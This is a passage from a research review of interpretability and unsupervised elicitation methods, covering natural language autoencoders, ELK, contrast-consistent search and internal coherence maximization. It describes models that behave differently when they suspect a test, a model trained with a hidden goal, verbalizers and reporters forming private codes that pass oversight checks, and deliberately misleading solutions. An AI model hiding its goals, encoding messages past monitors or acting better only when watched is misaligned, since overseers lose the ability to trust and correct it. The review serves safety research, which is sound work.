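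The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the addition might just have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and again added the difference. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than that of a random addition. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

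*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a weaker reading of this result. Adding the difference may work much like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect behaviour, but it leaves open whether the unedited explanation described a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else.

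The most practical success was helping researchers find a fault in Opus 4.6's training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the explanations named that language well before the model switched to it and almost never named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

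Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. An AI auditor had to find the goal without the training data that had created it. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could check the auditor's answers against ground truth. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The success rate was still low, and it depended on the choice of layer. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the goal behind them.

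### Measuring unspoken suspicion

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Claude models sometimes voice this suspicion, and Anthropic wanted to know how often they suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a response as suspicious if a judge model found signs of suspicion in any of its 50 explanations.

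They had no ground truth for what the model believed, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion:

- They compared test conversations with real ones. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never voiced any suspicion. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They added to the activations a direction derived from prompts that told the model it was in a test. The measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction.
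- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several differences were within the noise.

The measure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often the model suspects a test. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, so it missed some cases.

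*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but questions whether it is a belief. The activations might instead represent that the prompt sounds artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, which would move the measure in the same direction. This objection is strongest for the well-known benchmarks, where some explanations mentioned the benchmark by name, because a model can recognise a benchmark question without concluding anything about who is asking it.

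### False claims in the explanations

Explanations often contain confabulations. To study these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts, and a judge model compared each claim in the explanations with the original text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation cited a chronicle that did not appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

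To test whether the reconstructor can find these errors, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. A claim that doesn't match the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, but the results for individual explanations were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes this as a sign that the score follows closeness to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

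Repetition was a more useful sign, since claims that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for recurring themes when they read explanations. This is another consistency check, but the explanations it compares are far from independent, because one verbalizer generates them all and neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text.

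All these results concern claims about the text, which a reader can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no comparable test for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Training on deliberate falsehoods

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews an experiment that shows how little the round-trip score can depend on truth. Two researchers used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions used for the warm start. In the normal version, Claude described each text as well as it could, while in the second version it was told to write statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement about *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote in the second version that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

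Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. A judge model checked the claims in their explanations against 1,000 new texts. It counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text and gave partial credit if it was partly true.

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
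| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but left a tenfold gap in plausible claims. An evaluator who saw only the final scores of 0.70 and 0.68 would have little reason to prefer one system. Reinforcement learning also made the normal version less accurate while its FVE rose. More than 90% of the normal version's claims were implausible too, so the experiment compares a mostly wrong system with an almost entirely wrong one and does not show how a mostly accurate system would score.

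Reinforcement learning removed warm-start content that did not help the reconstructor. In a control run, every warm-start description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The sentence vanished from the explanations within 100 of about 780 training steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions through metaphors, which are harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that did not help the reconstructor left less room for others. Since the false claims survived training, the descriptions containing them must have included something useful.

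The reconstructor may have relied on the last word of the text, which Claude nearly always quoted correctly, even in descriptions that were otherwise false. That word seems to matter most for rebuilding an activation recorded at that point. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final passage of each description, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood stood for. Paraphrasing would not reveal such a code, because the code would be in the claims themselves.

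The main limit is scale. The researchers used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used in its own training run on that model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, as are 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE is lower, at 0.61. FVE figures for different target models are not strictly comparable, but this result is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

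### Why squared error can miss useful information

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked confabulation during training on three open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text, leaving out predictions about the text that would follow and claims about hidden computation.

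They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the explanations' claims, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 93%. In their own training run on Qwen, one source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three wrong names. The explanation had the right kind of fact and could have helped the reconstructor, but it would have misled a reader.

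An index of confabulation and writing defects rose with the FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The index averages both kinds of fault, so these correlations do not measure confabulation alone. Any two quantities that rise over a training run will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Still, confabulation itself grew by up to 11 percentage points, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a flat rate on Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will remove false claims.

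The explanations became more useful at the same time. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model an explanation without the source text and asked a question about the text, such as who had lent a book to whom. They then repeated the question with a mismatched explanation, which described a similar text with the opposite answer. The judge became better at telling the two cases apart as training went on. Most of this improvement came from more wrong answers on the mismatched explanations, and less came from more right answers on the matched ones.

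Lek and colleagues also identify a kind of information that squared error cannot reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is useful and true. Without it, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, for an average of 2. With it, only right and left remain, and the error is 0 or 4, which also averages 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case. The general formula for the lowest expected error is

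2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left cancel out, as do all four directions together, so μ is zero with or without the explanation. The verbalizer earns nothing for the true statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and asks it to separate out the noise. The noisy copy is ah + bε, where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Suppose the true direction is right and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. The reconstructor cannot tell which of the two is correct from the copy alone, but the word "horizontal" excludes up, so the true statement now lowers the error. The verbalizer's reward is

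R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost no noise. In the example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2. This is one bit, exactly the information gained by cutting four equally likely options to two.

The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support, for Anthropic's released autoencoders and for two training methods that Lek and colleagues ran.

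| Target model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained with squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as the squared-error version's for classifying texts, with accuracy within one percentage point on every model. They were slightly worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a user, and slightly better for Gemma. More than 60% of claims were still unsupported, so Flow-NLA is only a partial remedy. It mainly prevents the growth in confabulation that squared error causes. It still has no term for truth, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording too.

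### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï distinguishes two possible uses of an explanation. Identification means picking out the activation it describes from a set of other activations. Discrimination means telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. Chalnev's matching test measured identification. Someone who uses explanations to monitor a model needs discrimination, but training never requires an explanation to rule out a false account.

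No standard monitor existed for such a test, so Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, which was scored by its cosine similarity to the real one. This method should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and a human monitor could not compare an account with the real activation.

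The original explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, drawn from 40 conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model write versions of the original with a single claim changed. In one conversation about trademark compliance, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 conversations in the sample, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with chance.

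A false word barely affects the score because of the geometry of the reconstruction error. The reconstruction from an original explanation already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows by only about 0.06 degrees. Using the explanation of another conversation increases the error by about 24 degrees, and even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average. The score therefore penalises rewording a true explanation far more than making one word of it false.

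The rivals came from an outside model, so their style might have put them at a disadvantage or confused the reconstructor. Denamganaï tested this by having the same model reword explanations without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Private vocabulary is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor discrimination.

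A harder problem is that the test assumes the original explanation is true. Denamganaï states this assumption, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder lacked support in the text. If the original detail was false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor's score to fall when another false detail replaces it, which would pull the result towards 50%. A better test would compare rivals only with claims that the conversation confirms.

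The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading the conversation itself. To test claims about what the model plans or intends, a researcher would already need to know whether they are true, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Even perfect identification may mostly reflect a good summary of the prompt. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbalizer, with a loss in quality equal to roughly 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If much of an explanation works equally well for a different model, that part is probably about the text, which both models can read, rather than anything specific to the target model's processing.

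### Testing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published in July 2026, measures how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The test changes one claim to a false alternative and records the fall in the reconstruction score:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

A perfect reconstruction has an r of 1, and chance has an r of 0. A claim counts as grounded if r falls by more than a small threshold. On the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, explanations had an average r of 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the explanations left r high, but r collapsed when the researcher masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on any single fact.

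The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. A probe also had trouble reading specific facts from these activations, which suggests that many of the facts were missing. The verbalizer invented details in their place, and the reconstructor could not penalise them.

Grounded claims can also be false. The paper shows this with small models trained on invented stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement. For example, the verbalizer might consistently name the wrong object for a certain kind of scene, and the reconstructor would learn what the wrong name stood for.

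Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output exposed the codes. The share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the text fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. This check is stronger than paraphrasing because it can detect codes in the claims as well as in the wording. The stories were far simpler than real text, and nobody has shown that the large autoencoders have such codes, but the falsehood experiment on Qwen gave the result one would expect if they could.

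Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims did not help. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but the separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The paper instead proposes RECAP, which changes the target model. During training, small linear predictors encourage the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. In the invented stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the target model lost almost none of its language ability.

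On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the verbalizers were right about the chosen facts only 44–46% of the time, though without RECAP they were almost never right. An independent probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote explanations to make them false while keeping a high reconstruction score, the probe still ranked correctly 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance. However, developers have to choose the facts before training and supply the right answers, which loses the main advantage of a natural language autoencoder, its ability to describe things nobody thought to ask about.

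### Sufficient and faithful explanations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, from October 2026, calls an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and faithful if what it says about the activation's role is true. The reconstruction score tests only sufficiency, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about what the activation does.

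The paper describes a hypothetical explanation with two clauses: the activation responds to words such as "sorry", and it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second describes what the activation does and may add nothing to the reconstruction. In that case, deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

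An intervention can test such a claim. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in choosing the state, the answer probably would not have changed this way.

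Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions and other independent checks in their case studies, and they advise treating explanations as hypotheses. The paper agrees but argues that this advice is hardest to follow where the tool matters most. Researchers could search the training data to explain the Russian answers. But when they suspect that a released model has a hidden goal, they have no planted goal to compare the explanation with and may not know which behaviour would confirm it.

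The paper proposes three conditions for using explanations as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of claims about an activation's role with interventions that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. They should report these claims in a separate field from the words that merely identify the activation. They should also do more checking when a mistake would be more serious, and always report how often the verbalizer confabulates on claims that people can check.

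The reconstructor can make the interventions easier. A researcher edits the claim and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations, as in the rhyming experiment. If they are the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The claim must be specific enough to predict such a change. "The model is deciding to soften bad news" is specific enough, because reversing it should make the bad news blunter, but an explanation that lists only a text's topic and style is not.

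## Finding what a model knows from logical consistency alone

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it knows even when its developers cannot check the answer. This problem also limits tests of natural language autoencoders.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI runs the building's machinery. It chooses its actions using a predictor, a model that takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a security camera will show. The AI carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to human judges.

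Some plans produce a good video even though the diamond is stolen. For example, if a plan ends with a thief holding a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will show a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the picture, so in a sense it has information about the theft.

The developers could therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions about what the predictor has worked out. They could train it on simple cases, in which people are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

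- The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If the labellers make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

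### Consistent answers from the wrong reporter

Logical checks do not distinguish between the two reporters. After the theft, the human simulator would answer that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has taken it and that the camera is working. These answers are consistent with each other because they all describe what a deceived person would believe.

Christiano and colleagues' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reviews the 197 entries, some of which used consistency. One group rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using its answers as a code, much as CycleGAN hid photographs in its maps. Wherever a person would be unsure of the answer, the reporter could say "yes" or "no" to pass information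 to the second AI, regardless of the truth. Many entrants required the answers to be consistent so that the reporter could not choose each one independently.

The Alignment Research Center thought this would make a code much harder to compute, but not impossible. The reporter could choose one complete possible world that fits the video and describe it faithfully, so that its answers would all be consistent and its choice of world would carry the code. For example, events on the dark side of the moon have almost no logical connection to the diamond, so the reporter could say anything about them. Developers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but the video also doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is what they most need to know. The organisation accepted that this objection makes an extra pessimistic assumption, that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently,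 and gave prizes to entries that only this objection could defeat.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were more hopeful about consistency. They argued that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a language model are likely to obey. If so, a probe trained only to follow those rules should find the model's representation of truth, with no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

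1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair: x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true and the other false.
2. Record the model's activation for each text. Then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation stops the probe from simply detecting the last word.
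3. Use a probe to convert each normalised activation into a probability p that the text is true.
4. Train the probe to lower the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

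To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a result above 0.5 counts as "Yes". However, a probe that gets every answer backwards can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires ground truth. They also describe how, in principle, statements joined by "and" could identify the correct interpretation without labels.

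Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. (These averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets.)

CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. These questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have imitated the errors while its activations still represented the truth, or the unusual prompt may have confused it. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, which suggests confusion. They did not test models that lie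 deliberately.

A simpler method leaves out the consistency rule. It subtracts one normalised activation in each pair from the other, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. This method was right 70.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore came from the contrast pairs, and little from the rule that probabilities must add up to 1.

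Burns and colleagues took PCA's success as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning a property of the inputs that a model represents strongly. But PCA finds whichever feature makes the largest difference within the pairs, and that feature may have nothing to do with truth.

### Why any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can also minimize the loss by tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Such a probe gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 for the others.

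| Question | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | No |

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, although two of the three answers are wrong. The same substitution gives zero loss for every other way of dividing the questions. CCS compares only the two texts within a pair, so it never penalises the probe for classifying cats as both mammals and reptiles.

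A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Replacing both probabilities in a pair, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) reverses the probe's answer to that question. The loss stays the same if the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which Farquhar and colleagues ensure with a small correction to the original formula. Reversing answers one at a time can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any other feature, with exactly the same loss.

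The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can reach zero loss only by reading a feature that affects the "Yes" and "No" activations in opposite ways. A feature that only encodes that a question mentions an animal is the same in both texts, so a probe that reads it gives p(x⁺) = p(x⁻) = 1 and has a consistency loss of 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models contain unwanted features that meet this condition.

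### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for such features in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. In the main test, the contrast pairs were film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". CCS, PCA and a clustering method all classified the reviews well. The researchers then added a random word to the end of each text, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

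All three methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews. PCA and clustering now mostly separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting weights, but a substantial share of its 50 runs perfectly separated the reviews by word.

Because real data rarely contains anything so artificial, another experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave a randomly chosen opinion from Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the review.

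Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. This is a simpler explanation than the probes having found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

A subtler version left out Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose a text's topic, and the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she opposed capitalism and avoided saying "company". Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

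The effects also depended on the model and the prompt. The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, than on Chinchilla. The methods followed Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times, and the subtler version had little effect. The experiments therefore show that the methods can find another feature instead of truth, but not that they always will.

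Across these datasets, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. An evaluator therefore could not treat PCA's results as independent confirmation of CCS's, even though only CCS uses a logical rule.

More consistency rules might help, because a probe that detects random words such as Banana and Shed would probably fail a test that compared its answers to related questions. But Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what other people believe, and a person's beliefs obey roughly the same rules as the model's own. On their view, stricter rules would therefore not exclude the human simulator, a probe that reports what a person believes. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs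 of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't train a probe on activations. It has a language model label a whole set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for this is mutual predictability:

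Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives to that label when its prompt contains the other claims and their labels. Each claim adds zero to the score if P is 1 and a negative amount if P is lower. The score is high when the labels seem to follow one concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness.

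Labelling every claim "true" can also score well, because the pattern is so easy to continue. ICM therefore subtracts the number of logical contradictions:

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The weight α sets the balance between the two. The logical rules are that two different answers to one problem cannot both be correct, and that response A cannot be both better and worse than response B.

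There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions that the new label causes, if necessary by changing older labels.
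4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a poor early solution.

The researchers then trained Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives their accuracy on new examples, along with the best accuracy of a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS probe |
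|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | | |

On the first two tasks and the last, ICM came within about one percentage point of training on the correct labels. People are only about 60% accurate at guessing a blogger's gender, so ICM drew out an ability on that task that human labels could not have taught well. On the Alpaca task, ICM beat training on labels from individual people, although success was measured against the majority view of four people.

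Wen and colleagues thought these results looked too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from their files and repeated the experiments. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. They could not rule out that Llama had seen the public test questions during its original training.

Logical consistency contributed less to the results than the model's own assessment of which labels belong together. Removing the contradiction term made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, however, the search without this term almost always gave every example the same label, a trivial solution that the logical rules prevent.

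The researchers also built a task on which the method should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, counted that one as better, as a user who prefers such poems would, and asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. No method could have guessed this preference without being told, so the result is not due to a fault in the search, but it does show that ICM can recover only concepts already salient to the model. Labels based on the model's ordinary idea of a good poem could be highly coherent and still wrong for this user.

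In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on them. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training and normally learns from human preferences. They used this one to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. A separate reward model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with correct labels.

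### Where the missing supervision comes from

How can labels improve when nobody supplies the answers? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

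which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set.

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely individual answers. In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But the two together have a probability of only 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is more coherent, with a base-2 log probability of −1.74 against −2.51.

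ICM maximises a close variant of this quantity, in which each answer depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model also fits their framework.

The value of −χ is the number of bits needed to write down the answers for a reader who has the pretrained model. This connects coherence to a classic result in learning theory, that simpler hypotheses generalise more reliably. If N of the questions, chosen at random, have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ

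|overall accuracy − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For example, with 1,000 known answers and a δ of 0.05, a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the known questions. If it takes 500 bits, the margin is 71 points, which is nearly useless.

The bound connects coherence to truth only through the N known answers. A coherent set of answers that is wrong on those questions is probably wrong on the others too. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone can work because the pretrained model already encodes many known answers. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind comes from the model closest to the process that produces the correct answers. They haven't compared their method directly with other ways of favouring simple hypotheses.

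One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that such a theory conflicts with most of a model's pretraining text and so scores low, but they leave open whether this is always enough to single out the truth. Their reply is convincing for falsehoods that most text contradicts, and ICM's success on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, supports it. It is less convincing for errors that most writers share and for questions that nobody has yet been able to answer. Evaluators most need a substitute for ground truth on those unanswered questions.

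In one experiment, coherence helped detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to small groups of related maths problems. A much weaker model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time. But the honest solutions did more to help the model predict one another, and a score based on this separated the two kinds better than the individual probabilities did. A prompt told GPT-5 to write the misleading solutions, so the result may not carry over to a model that has learned to deceive.

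Another experiment showed that searching for coherence for too long can reduce accuracy. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, each time using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Part of that peak is luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores, but the researchers also saw some runs collapse onto a narrow range of answers. They recommend stopping early and choosing when to stop by measuring accuracy or some other desired property. An evaluator without ground truth cannot use accuracy to make that choice.

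### Stress tests with competing features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that most of this research uses unusually favourable datasets. These datasets seldom contain a feature more salient than truth, they have equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question has an answer. The researchers tested what happens when these conditions do not hold.

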